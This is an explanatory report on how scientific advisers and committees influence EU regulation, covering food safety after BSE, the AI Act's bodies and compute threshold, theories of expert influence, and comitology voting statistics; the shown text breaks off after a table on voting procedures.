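# Technical expertise and influence in multilevel AI regulatory bodies

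## Who advises and who decides in a multilevel regulatory body?

Several bodies make and apply the European Union's rules on food, medicines, chemicals and, since 2024, artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and adopts most of the detailed rules. Specialised agencies and panels of scientists advise it, committees of officials from the 27 member states vote on many of its drafts, and national authorities apply the rules in their own countries. The scientists have no vote at any of these stages, and neither do the secretariats, the permanent staff who organise the experts' work and often draft their texts. Both groups can still have a lot of influence, because ministers and officials seldom know enough to check a toxicologist's or a machine-learning researcher's reasoning.

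Advice has influence if the decision would have been different without it. Expert authority means that others defer to someone they recognise as knowledgeable, without checking the reasons. A panel can have authority without influence, for instance if it is widely respected but only ever confirms what ministers have already decided.

### Why the EU splits the work

The EU governs mostly by writing rules. It runs few public services, and a common market in food or medicines works only if every country accepts the same limits and tests. *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions* (Allegra, 2026) gives this as the reason experts are so prominent in Brussels. It cites Anne Glover, a former chief scientific adviser to the Commission's president, as saying that EU policy is more technical than national policy because most of it concerns standardisation and harmonisation.

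Under the EU treaties, member states normally carry out EU law, so a French authority, for example, inspects a French warehouse. When the details must be the same everywhere, a law can empower the Commission to adopt an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply that law. National governments wanted to monitor this power, so their officials sit on committees that vote on the Commission's drafts, a system known as comitology.

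Lawyers long read *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, as a bar on giving wide discretion to outside bodies, including EU agencies. This is one reason why the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives opinions and the Commission makes the decisions. National regulators coordinate through shared boards and agencies, an arrangement political scientists call a regulatory network.

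### Mad cow disease and the separation of assessment from management

Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of a danger, such as how likely an additive is to damage DNA at the doses people eat. Risk management is the political choice of what to do about it, which also depends on costs, trade and how much danger the public will accept. Until the 1990s, the same institutions normally did both in Europe.

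Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle, discredited that arrangement. It spread through British herds from the mid-1980s while ministers told the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. Drawing on the policy scholars Erik Millstone and Patrick van Zwanenberg, Allegra identifies three problems with food regulation in those years. The authorities that protected consumers also promoted industry and trade. Small groups of scientists with industry ties gave the advice. Policymakers then claimed to base their decisions on "sound science" alone, which hid the uncertainties and commercial aims and let the experts take the blame.

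The remedy was to separate the two jobs. After a further scandal, over dioxin in animal feed, the Commission proposed an independent food authority in a White Paper in 2000, and the General Food Law of 2002 created EFSA. EFSA assesses risks and the Commission manages them. EFSA's opinions come from committees of mostly academic scientists who have other jobs, and its staff help collect and analyse the evidence. At the US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, full-time regulatory scientists do the assessment in-house and outsiders review it. According to research that Allegra cites, the Europeans hoped that "the best scientists", rather than specialists in regulation, would win back public confidence.

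The reform left unclear whether the experts were meant to be independent from industry or from politicians, since official documents praised their independence without specifying which. Advising and deciding are also hard to separate in practice, because someone in the Commission words the question the scientists answer, and the scientists have to judge how much evidence is enough. The Commission conceded in its 2001 White Paper on European governance that it was "often unclear who is actually deciding - experts or those with political authority".

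### One decision, from opinion to inspection

Suppose a company wants to sell a weedkiller with a new active ingredient. It sends its studies to one member state, whose authority acts as rapporteur, leading the assessment and drafting the text. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) circulates the draft to experts from the other member states, then completes the risk assessment by publishing a conclusion on what harm the substance might do, at what exposure, and where data are missing.

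Commission officials next write a draft implementing act that approves the substance, refuses it or attaches conditions. A standing committee of member-state officials votes on the draft under the examination procedure and can block it by a qualified majority. If the committee doesn't block it, the Commission adopts the act, which binds everyone in the EU. National authorities then decide which products containing the substance may be sold in their territory, and their inspectors check shops and farms.

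So the scientists act early, and politics has two clear chances to depart from their conclusion, when the Commission drafts and when the committee votes. (National authorities get something like a third when they license products.)

The European Commission has already used the second half of this route to adopt a measure under the AI Act. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates AI models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission drafted it, the AI Committee of member-state officials gave its opinion, and the Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026. The recitals state that the measures accord with the committee's opinion and mention no scientific opinion. That is unsurprising for most of the text, which covers matters such as a company's right to at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. But the regulation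 also specifies what kinds of access an evaluator may demand, including access to source code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and machine-learning researchers would have had relevant advice on that point.

### The bodies of the AI Act

The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under the definition reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 65*, any reference to the AI Office in the Act is a reference to the Commission, so the Office is not an agency like EFSA. The Commission can demand access to a model, fine its provider and, where it sees an urgent risk of serious damage, keep the model off the market while it investigates.

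Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check AI systems, meaning finished products and services, on their own markets. In 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced their role. It gave the AI Office sole charge of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. Even where a company builds a system on its own model, national authorities remain responsible for systems that form part of regulated products or critical infrastructure, certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide, and systems for the courts. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, order changes and impose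 fines. A national authority that suspects a breach involving one of these systems can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state, one of whom chairs it. Its role is to "advise and assist" the Commission and the member states, according to *Art. 66 AI Act*, as reprinted by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it provides the Board's secretariat and prepares the agenda under *Article 65* in the European Commission's consolidated text.

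Like the Board, the AI Committee consists of member-state officials, so the two are easy to confuse. The Committee votes on draft implementing acts under the general comitology rules, which apply through Article 98 (reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 98 Committee Procedure*). It can block a draft that would have bound companies, but it cannot give a company an order.

The Commission selects up to 60 independent experts for the scientific panel. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models, and can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal, reasoned warning about a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set up the panel. National officials had a say in the terms on which the scientists work because the regulation was an implementing act under the examination procedure. On 1 June 2026, the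 Commission announced that it had appointed 60 members for two years (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

The same announcement named the Advisory Forum, whose members come from universities, civil society and industry, including small firms. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the standardisation bodies. The Forum gives technical advice on a wide range of questions, including standards.

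Of these six bodies, only the AI Office (acting as the Commission) and the market surveillance authorities can bind a company. The Board, the panel and the Forum advise, and their advice differs in legal weight. On several matters the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, which means it must engage with the opinion but need not agree with it.

The Omnibus made that phrase more important. Codes of practice are detailed documents that model providers can follow to meet their duties. The Act originally let the Commission approve them by implementing act, which required a committee vote. The European Union removed that power, reasoning that the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate after hearing the Board, and national officials can no longer vote to block it.

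Under the AI Act, one department of the Commission both evaluates AI models and decides what to do about them. The scientific panel provides outside judgment, and the Commission may hire independent experts for an evaluation, but the Act did not create a separate risk assessor like the one set up for food safety after BSE.

### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The legal definition, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models that companies use only for research or prototyping before release.

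Some of these models carry systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, offers two routes into this class. A model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary sums that computers do with decimal numbers. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then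 by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24,

just under the line. Twice the data would put it well over.

Applying this test doesn't require a scientist, which is much of its appeal. Expert judgment is needed for exceptions. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a company over the threshold can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. Below the threshold, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the panel. Designation then depends on arguments about what the model can do rather than on a calculation.

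The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act as hardware and algorithms improve. Delegated acts do not go through the AI Committee, but the European Parliament and the Council, where member-state governments sit, each have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act's duties start on different dates, and the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of the most demanding ones. The dates below come from the Omnibus and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

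| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers; governance bodies; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
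| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) running |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The European Parliament reports that the Commission requested the standards from the European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Neither body has a vote on the Act, but their lateness helped to delay the rules for recruitment, credit scoring and similar uses by sixteen months.

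The postponement did not cover the rules for general-purpose models. Providers must already document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that carry systemic risk have further duties. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the AI Office has been able since August 2026 to demand access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can for now enforce the bans and the transparency rules, but the high-risk rules, which will make up most of their work, do not yet apply.

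## What does it mean for experts to have influence, and how can it be measured?

Influence is hard to observe because officials rarely record what they would have decided without advice. Researchers often study something easier, such as whether officials consulted experts, whether people trust those experts, or how often decisions match the experts' recommendations. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993), a study of how American agencies use science, describes two cases from the 1980s in which these did not coincide.

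The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once asked a board of three scientists to hear evidence on the sweetener aspartame. The board wanted more tests on whether it caused brain tumours, but the FDA approved it for certain uses without waiting for them. The scientists had about as much access as an adviser can get, but no visible influence on the outcome.

In the other, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that Alar, a plant growth regulator, posed a significant cancer risk and should come off the market promptly. The agency's scientific panel rejected all the animal studies behind this conclusion. The panel changed the EPA's decision, because the agency saw no way to bypass it and asked the manufacturer for new studies instead. The panel had much less authority with the public. Environmental groups suspected its members of siding with industry, the new tests apparently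 confirmed the cancer findings, and people came to trust a campaign group's assessment more than the official one.

Kim, in a master's thesis on EU agencies, counts only persuasion as influence. Advisers have influence when their information or arguments lead others to think or act as the advisers wish. Under this definition the Alar panel probably had no influence, because it seems to have stopped the EPA's staff without convincing them. The panel did have influence if the test is whether the decision changed.

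Influence is hard to distinguish from prior agreement. A minister who always meant to ban a pesticide, and then receives an opinion in favour of a ban, leaves the same written record as a minister whom the opinion persuaded. Influence also differs from independence, because an agency may be free to write what it likes only because nobody intends to act on it. Ossege's *European Regulatory Agencies in EU Decision-Making* covers the autonomy of three EU agencies and their influence in separate chapters.

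### Majone: delegation makes promises credible

In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1998) argues that a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why elected politicians hand power to experts, since politicians write very detailed tax laws and ministries can hire consultants. Delegation also saves legislators time and lets them avoid blame, but this was equally true in earlier decades, when European governments seldom delegated.

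Majone's main explanation is that politicians need to make promises that people will believe. For example, an electricity company cannot move a power station once it is built, and a government facing an election will be tempted to force prices below cost. The company can foresee this, so it doesn't build. The promise of fair treatment is more believable if an independent regulator sets the prices. Majone cites economic historians who use this argument to explain why nearly thirty American states took utility regulation away from their cities between 1907 and 1922.

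On this account, politicians should let the experts' judgment stand even when it hurts, because overruling them would make the promise less credible. A finance minister may understand inflation as well as any central banker, but delegation still helps because everyone knows the minister will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election.

Most EU scientific bodies only advise, however, and ministers can ignore advice without taking back any power. Majone (1997), in *The New European Agencies*, argued that agencies without formal powers could still regulate through information if people found it credible. Credibility depends on an agency's reputation, and experts in an international network have an extra reason to resist political pressure, because colleagues abroad would notice if they gave in.

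The evidence for the credibility argument is mixed. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation, distinguishing delegation to the Commission for credibility from delegation for efficiency. Legislators had generally attached more constraints to the credibility cases, which fits poorly with a theory that delegation works because politicians give up control.

### Haas: experts who share a diagnosis

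In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, Haas (1992) examines what happens when governments don't know what they want. For example, a government that has just learned of a hole in the ozone layer has no settled view of its own interests, so it turns to people who can explain the problem. Their explanation determines which options seem sensible.

Haas calls a group of experts an epistemic community if they share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Sharing a profession or sitting on the same panel is not enough. The 60 members of the AI Act's scientific panel would qualify only if they broadly agreed on how AI models cause harm and what governments should do about it.

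Haas expects experts' influence to be greatest after a crisis or a failed policy, or when officials regulate something for the first time. It should last longer if members of the expert community take posts in ministries and international secretariats. But he also notes that governments have reacted differently to the same agreed evidence, and that the distribution of power between states still affects how far any of them follow the experts. Expert agreement can even end cooperation. In talks on international commodity agreements, the new consensus was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the talks collapsed.

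Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research on epistemic communities had been limited to groups of scientists and to single cases. This probably makes the theory look better supported than it is, because researchers are less likely to choose a network that nobody listened to for a case study.

### Jasanoff: advisers help to draw the line between science and policy

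Majone and Haas write as though experts' knowledge is largely complete before they start advising. Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, thinks that much of it takes shape while they advise. Regulators need answers by a legal deadline, and often have to rely on unpublished company studies. A toxicologist and an epidemiologist may disagree about what counts as a well-controlled experiment. The scientists have to settle such points by negotiation, and their views on how much risk is tolerable inevitably influence what they decide.

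The line between science and policy is therefore open to dispute, and where it is drawn affects who gets to decide. If everyone accepts that the meaning of "adverse health effect" is a scientific question, scientists will answer it. Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, found that in disputes over cancer-causing chemicals, scientists, officials and interest groups all described issues as science or policy to claim the right to interpret the evidence.

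She expects advice to hold up better when scientists, officials and interested parties can talk it through than when scientists act as judges. (Theorists of deliberative supranationalism have a similar hope for the committees of national officials that vote on EU rules.) In her 1993 study, she gives the example of sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe allergic reactions. An expert panel first proposed warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, food companies and researchers, it decided that labels would not protect sensitive people enough and recommended banning some uses, notably on fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA agreed, and nobody seriously objected.

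The EPA's dealings with its advisers on ozone, a component of smog, support the same conclusion. In the late 1970s the agency tried to bypass a critical committee by consulting a friendlier one, and was sued. In the next review it met its advisers repeatedly and let them discuss what counted as an adverse effect, and they came to support its method. But the EPA had also improved the method in the meantime, as Jasanoff concedes, so the closer consultation may only partly explain their support. Four cases in one country are also limited evidence for a general rule.

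Jasanoff still wants scientists to have their own institution, because people need to see that somebody independent has checked the evidence. But she rejects the idea that officials can sort every question cleanly into science or policy. Her argument applies to the EU's reforms after mad cow disease, because Allegra, drawing on the sociologist Pierre-Benoît Joly, traces EFSA's authority to a rigid boundary between science and policy. If Jasanoff is right, that boundary will break down when people contest the judgments in a scientific opinion.

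### Boswell: what officials want the knowledge for

*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) distinguishes three ways in which the people who commission expert advice use it. In instrumental use, they want to solve a problem. In legitimising use, they want to be seen consulting experts, because that makes their organisation look competent and helps it keep its budget and powers. In substantiating use, they already hold a position and want support for it against opponents.

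Boswell expects organisations to use expertise instrumentally mainly where people judge them by their results, as with an agency whose failures make the news. Legitimising use suits organisations that people judge by their statements and decisions. Officials will look for evidence to substantiate their position when a policy is in dispute and their opponents accept that evidence can settle it.

An outside observer can tell the uses apart by finding out who reads a study and who gets told about it.

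| Use | What the officials writing the policy do | Publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Help choose the topic and use the findings closely | No particular effort |
| Legitimising | Have little contact with the research | Wide |
| Substantiating | Take up findings that suit them, with little interest in the methods | Aimed at the people they need to convince |

How officials respond to an unwelcome finding should be an especially good test of why they wanted the research, though this goes a little beyond Boswell's own list. Officials who want to solve the problem will revise their draft. Those who want to look well informed can publish the study and carry on as before, while those who want support for a position they already hold will prefer that nobody sees it.

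Boswell applied the scheme to the European Migration Network, which the Commission set up in 2002, officially to improve policy. She interviewed nine officials, collected questionnaires from ten, attended three meetings and read the documents. The Commission's use of the network looks like legitimising use. Few Commission staff working on migration policy knew the network's studies, and one study, on the reception of asylum seekers, came out after the relevant directive was already in force. But the Commission paid for glossy brochures and sent them to members of the European Parliament with letters from its director-general.

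From about 2004, officials chose more topics that fitted planned proposals, and senior staff saw that studies could get governments used to discussing sensitive subjects, such as migrant health workers. Boswell calls the case a first check on whether the theory is plausible. She picked an insecure department in a contested field, where symbolic uses were most likely.

Advice shapes the decisions of the people who commissioned it only when they use it instrumentally, but substantiating use can still change other people's decisions. If the Commission uses a study that supports its existing position to persuade a hesitant government to drop its opposition, the study has influenced the vote even though it did not influence the Commission. A claim about influence therefore has to specify whose decision changed.

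### Where the accounts disagree

When a technical question that had drawn little attention becomes a public controversy, Majone would expect politicians to interfere unless a law or treaty deters them. For Haas, experts lose influence once governments have firm views, and Ossege similarly discusses how political attention can "crowd out" expert advice. Jasanoff would ask whether the opponents took part in the process before the controversy began.

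On Boswell's account, officials may cite experts more often than before because they now have opponents to convince. So a researcher who counts citations could find expertise becoming more prominent in the same years that it changes fewer decisions.

### How researchers measure influence

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step from drafts, minutes and letters. Haas calls such methods "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher works out who the experts were and what they believed, follows their contacts with decision-makers, identifies realistic outcomes that their advice ruled out, and tests other explanations. It also helps to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not.

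In the sulfites case, a simple count would record one opinion as followed. Tracing the drafts shows that the panel changed its own recommendation after the public meeting, so the people who spoke there probably had some of the influence. Tracing drafts takes a long time for each case, and researchers tend to choose famous cases. It is probably still the most practical method for a young body such as the AI Act's scientific panel, which has few decisions to count.

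Interviews are quicker, but the answers depend on who is asked. In Boswell's study, the officials who ran the migration network stressed how useful it was for policy, but an official outside that group could not remember colleagues ever mentioning it. Interviewers should therefore start with the supposed users of the advice, although those users may also prefer to describe their decisions as evidence-based.

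Surveys of reputation measure authority. In the late 1990s the European Commission had two consulting firms survey telecoms businesses and other interested parties in all 15 member states. *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* (Majone, 2000) reports that respondents had very little confidence in the EU committee that handled disputes between operators and national regulators. This finding doesn't show how often the committee changed an outcome. Surveys that ask a secretariat's staff about their own influence have a similar weakness.

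Text comparison means checking which limits, conditions and sentences from an opinion survive in the final act. It can reveal partial influence, for instance when the Commission approves a substance that the scientists disliked but copies their safety conditions. Shared wording isn't always evidence of influence, though, because the scientists may have taken a phrase from the Commission's original question, or the same official may have worked on both texts.

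Counting how often decisions match experts' opinions takes the least work of any method. It covers every case, including routine ones, and makes it easy to compare one year with another, but it can't show whether the experts influenced a decision or the decision-makers already agreed with them.

### An invented example: 100 opinions

As an invented example, suppose a scientific body gives 100 opinions and decision-makers follow 95 of them. Suppose also that in 80 cases they would have made the same choice without any opinion.

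| | Followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have chosen the same anyway | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Would have chosen differently | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All opinions | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The match rate is 95%, but the advice changed only 15 decisions. It could have changed 20, so its success rate is 75%.

More generally, let *m* be the match rate and *a* the share of cases in which decision-makers would have done the same anyway. If they follow the advice in all of those, the success rate in the remaining cases is

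*s* = (*m* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

Here that gives (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.75. The result depends heavily on *a*, which nobody observes directly. With the same 95% match rate, *s* would be 90% if *a* were 0.5, 50% if *a* were 0.9, and zero if *a* were 0.95, meaning the advice would have changed nothing.

A body with a much lower match rate can have more influence. If decision-makers follow a second body's opinions in 60 of 100 cases, but would have made the same decision anyway in 20 of those, its advice changed 40 decisions, more than twice as many as the first body's.

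To estimate *a*, a researcher needs evidence of what decision-makers wanted before they saw the opinion, such as an early Commission draft or a government's stated position. The match rate also depends on the choice of questions, and will be high if officials ask a panel only uncontroversial ones. Oliver and Pearce, in a report published by the British Academy, find that policymakers can affect the role of science by how they present problems. A simple count of matches also gives an opinion on a minor flavouring the same weight as one on a major pesticide.

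### When experts anticipate objections

Suppose the first body faces the same 100 questions again, but its members have grown tired of being overruled. They expect to be overruled on 12 of the 20 disputed opinions, so they rewrite those to fit what the decision-makers want. The 12 include the five they would have lost and seven they would have won, but the members can't know in advance which are which.

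After the rewriting, 92 opinions match what decision-makers would have done anyway. In the other eight, the experts still recommend something different, and decision-makers follow all eight. The match rate has risen from 95% to 100%, while the number of changed decisions has fallen from 15 to eight. Even the corrected success rate has risen, from 15 out of 20 to eight out of eight, because the experts now avoid disputes they might lose.

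Experts do not always lose influence by giving way. If they had correctly guessed which five cases they would lose and conceded only those, the match rate would still have reached 100% and they would still have changed 15 decisions, although the public would not have learned that the scientists disagreed. Experts can even gain influence by conceding part of their position. Suppose scientists think a safe limit is 10 units, while officials plan to set 50 and would dismiss anything below 30. Recommending 30 would lower the limit by 20 units, whereas recommending 10 would not change it.

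An outsider who sees only the published figure of 30 can't tell whether it was a clever compromise or the scientists' honest estimate. To find out, they would need an early draft or a panel member willing to talk about what the panel left out.

Decision-makers also anticipate what experts will say. A Commission official who expects a damaging opinion may drop a proposal before asking for one. The experts have then changed the outcome without writing anything, and counting the opinions that officials followed would leave out this influence.

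## What happens to scientific advice when member states vote?

National officials vote on the Commission's draft, which may differ from the scientific opinion it is based on. When a committee rejects a draft, it may be rejecting the scientists' advice or defending it, and nobody can tell which from the vote totals alone.

### The examination procedure, step by step

Regulation 182/2011 has two main procedures. Under the advisory procedure, the committee's opinion does not bind the Commission. The examination procedure is stricter, and legislators normally choose it for measures of general scope and for farming, fisheries, the environment, health and safety, trade and tax. (The AI Committee uses it too.)

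A Commission official chairs the committee but has no vote. The chair presents the draft, the national officials discuss it, and the chair can change the text to win more support before the vote.

A positive opinion requires a qualified majority for the draft, which is at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A negative opinion requires the same majority against it. If neither side reaches that threshold, the result is "no opinion". Abstentions count toward neither majority, so they make this result more likely. If 14 countries vote for a draft, five vote against and eight abstain, the committee has given no opinion, although supporters outnumber opponents by almost three to one.

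No opinion normally leaves the Commission free to adopt the draft. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021) lists three exceptions:

- The draft concerns tax, financial services, certain trade safeguards, or the health or safety of humans, animals or plants.
- The underlying law rules out adoption without an opinion.
- A simple majority of the committee's members (14 of 27) opposes the draft.

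Nearly everything that food and medicines scientists advise on counts as health or safety, so a deadlock in these fields temporarily blocks the draft. The Commission can then amend the draft and return to the same committee, or take the original to the appeal committee. The same countries sit on the appeal committee, but Fernández-Pasarín, Dehousse and Plaza (2021) found in *Comitology* that they usually send diplomats from their permanent missions in Brussels.

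| Result of the vote | In the first committee | In the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Positive opinion | The Commission adopts the act | The Commission adopts the act |
| No opinion | The Commission may adopt it, unless an exception applies | The Commission may adopt it |
| Negative opinion | The Commission can't adopt it, but may amend it or appeal | The Commission can't adopt it |

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) confirms that the exceptions no longer apply on appeal. Opponents of a pesticide or a modified crop therefore need 15 countries with 65% of the population to stop a Commission that is determined to approve it. Supporters don't need any votes, so in theory the Commission could adopt a draft even if every government abstained.

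Before 2011 the Commission had less freedom. Under the "regulatory" procedure, which covered many health measures, it needed a qualified majority in favour (Christiansen and Piedrafita, 2008, *Comitology Committees in the Enlarged European Union*). Without one, it had to send the measure to the Council.

### How often governments object

Fernández-Pasarín and colleagues collected records of 7,337 votes in 222 committees from the Commission's public register, about 91% of all votes between 2008 and 2013. The Commission got a positive opinion in 96.98% of these votes and a negative one in nine. The remaining votes, around 210, ended without an opinion.

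Many of the positive opinions were not unanimous. At least one government voted against or abstained in 22.65% of all votes. At least one voted against in 13.40% and at least one abstained in 16.34%, so around 7% of votes had both. The 2011 reform made little difference to these patterns, but they varied a lot between policy fields.

| Policy field | Votes with at least one objection or abstention |
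|---|---|
| Budget | 100% |
| Taxation and customs | 67.83% |
| Climate | 51.43% |
| Environment | 49.10% |
| Eurostat (statistics) | 46.79% |
| Energy | 46.27% |
| Agriculture | 38.29% |
| Health and food safety | 17.16% |

The low figure for health and food safety is a bit misleading. This field produced 39.4% of all votes, and the committee on human medicines alone held 1,257 of them. A Commission official told the researchers that national medicines agencies usually reach agreement before a draft reaches that committee. Without the medicines votes, the share for the rest of the field could be as high as 30%.

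Health and food safety also produced three of the four most lopsided defeats for the Commission. In those years each country's number of votes depended on its size. There were 345 votes in total until Croatia joined in 2013, and a qualified majority required 255. In 2008 a draft on antimicrobial washes for poultry carcasses lost by 316 votes to none, with 29 abstentions.

Two more of the four concerned Orphacol, a medicine for a rare liver disease. The medicines committee rejected the Commission's draft in 2011 by 266 votes to 79, and the appeal committee did the same by 281 to 64. The European Medicines Agency's scientists had recommended approving the drug and the Commission's draft refused it, so in this case the national officials were defending the scientific advice. (The fourth defeat was over study visits in an education programme.)

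### An index of opposition

A simple count of contested votes treats a single abstention by Malta like a revolt by 20 countries. Fernández-Pasarín and colleagues therefore constructed an index of how strongly governments opposed each draft:

*O* = (against + 0.5 × abstentions) / (for + absent + against + abstentions)

The index runs from 0, when no country objects, to 1, when every country votes against. An abstention counts as half a vote against. Absent countries count as supporters, because the regulation treats a government that does not respond by a written deadline as having agreed.

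In one vote in 2009, countries with 167 votes supported the draft, 109 opposed it, 65 abstained and 4 were absent. The index is

(109 + 0.5 × 65) / (167 + 4 + 109 + 65) = 141.5 / 345 = 0.41.

The researchers call opposition weak if it is equivalent to at most 90 votes against out of 345, which is just too few to block a qualified majority. They call it medium if it is above that but no more than half of the votes, as in the 2009 vote. Of the 1,662 contested votes, 1,486 had weak opposition and 153 had medium opposition. The opposition amounted to a majority in another 19 and to a qualified majority in the remaining four.

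Very different votes can get the same score. A 2012 vote with 149 for, 87 against and 109 abstaining also comes to 0.41, and so does a 2013 vote with 187 for, 125 against and 33 abstaining. More than half of the votes supported the draft in 2013, but only 43% did in 2012. The researchers do not say which of the three was the most contested.

Counting each abstention as half a vote against seems reasonable for measuring how much governments disliked a draft, but it's a poor guide to whether the draft passed. If 245 votes had supported a draft and 100 had abstained, the draft would have fallen ten votes short of a qualified majority and ended in deadlock, yet the index would be only 0.14, which counts as weak opposition. This is probably why the study has around 210 deadlocks but only 176 votes with medium or stronger opposition.

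### The figures for 2024

In 2024, the latest year covered by the European Commission's committee statistics, national officials gave 1,066 positive opinions and no negative ones on health and food safety. They deadlocked ten times, each time over genetically modified organisms (GMOs).

| Committee or field, 2024 | Positive | Negative | No opinion | Sent to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human medicines | 415 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
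| Veterinary medicines | 142 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Novel food and toxicological safety | 104 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pesticide legislation | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genetically modified food and feed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All health and food safety | 1,066 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All agriculture | 84 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two deadlocks in agriculture never reached the appeal committee, presumably because farm payments are not among the protected subjects and the Commission could go ahead anyway. Across all fields, the appeal committee dealt with 11 drafts in 2024. It gave no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted all 11.

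The medicines committee met only three times that year and gave each of its 415 opinions by written procedure, in which silence counts as consent. Its perfect record may reflect careful work in the national agencies beforehand, but in some cases it may just mean that nobody objected in time.

### Reasoned argument or national control?

Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer, who studied the EU's food committees in the 1990s, saw them as places of reasoned deliberation. In their view, known as deliberative supranationalism, the national officials are mostly specialists who meet often and come to care more about solving the problem than defending their ministry's position. They begin to resemble what Haas called an epistemic community. If this is right, scientific advice should have influence in committees, because a good argument can change a delegate's mind.

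Mark Pollack and Jens Blom-Hansen see the committees as instruments of national control, which was their original purpose. Blom-Hansen calls them "Councils in miniature". On this view, delegates mostly pass on their government's preferences, and scientific advice is adopted only when enough governments find it acceptable.

The delegates may have agreed so often because they persuaded one another, or because the Commission wrote drafts that it knew would pass. Robert (2019), in *The political use of expertise in EU decision-making*, describes committee discussions as taking place "in the shadow of the vote", because the Commission wants to avoid a defeat and the delegates know it.

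Fernández-Pasarín and colleagues looked for evidence that could separate the two. If regular contact makes delegates more willing to agree, committees that meet more often should reach more unanimous decisions. The correlation was −0.06, so there was practically no relationship. Agriculture is a good illustration. Christiansen and Piedrafita found that its committees met much more often than those in other fields, yet its share of contested votes was well above average. (Farm committees also deal with a lot of money, which gives governments something to fight about however well their delegates know each other.)

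The delegates also change more than the theory implies. Belgium sent seven people to a meeting of the farm markets committee in December 2010 and two to the next one, a month later. At least one country was missing from 43.72% of votes in 2008, though this fell to 19.91% by 2013.

The control account predicts more conflict under stricter procedures, because governments will have insisted on those where they expected to disagree with the Commission.

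| Procedure | Contested votes before the 2011 reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory with scrutiny (Parliament and Council can also veto) | 40.71% | 43.03% |
| Regulatory, replaced by examination | 36.32% | 21.02% |
| Advisory | 9.84% | 0.75% |

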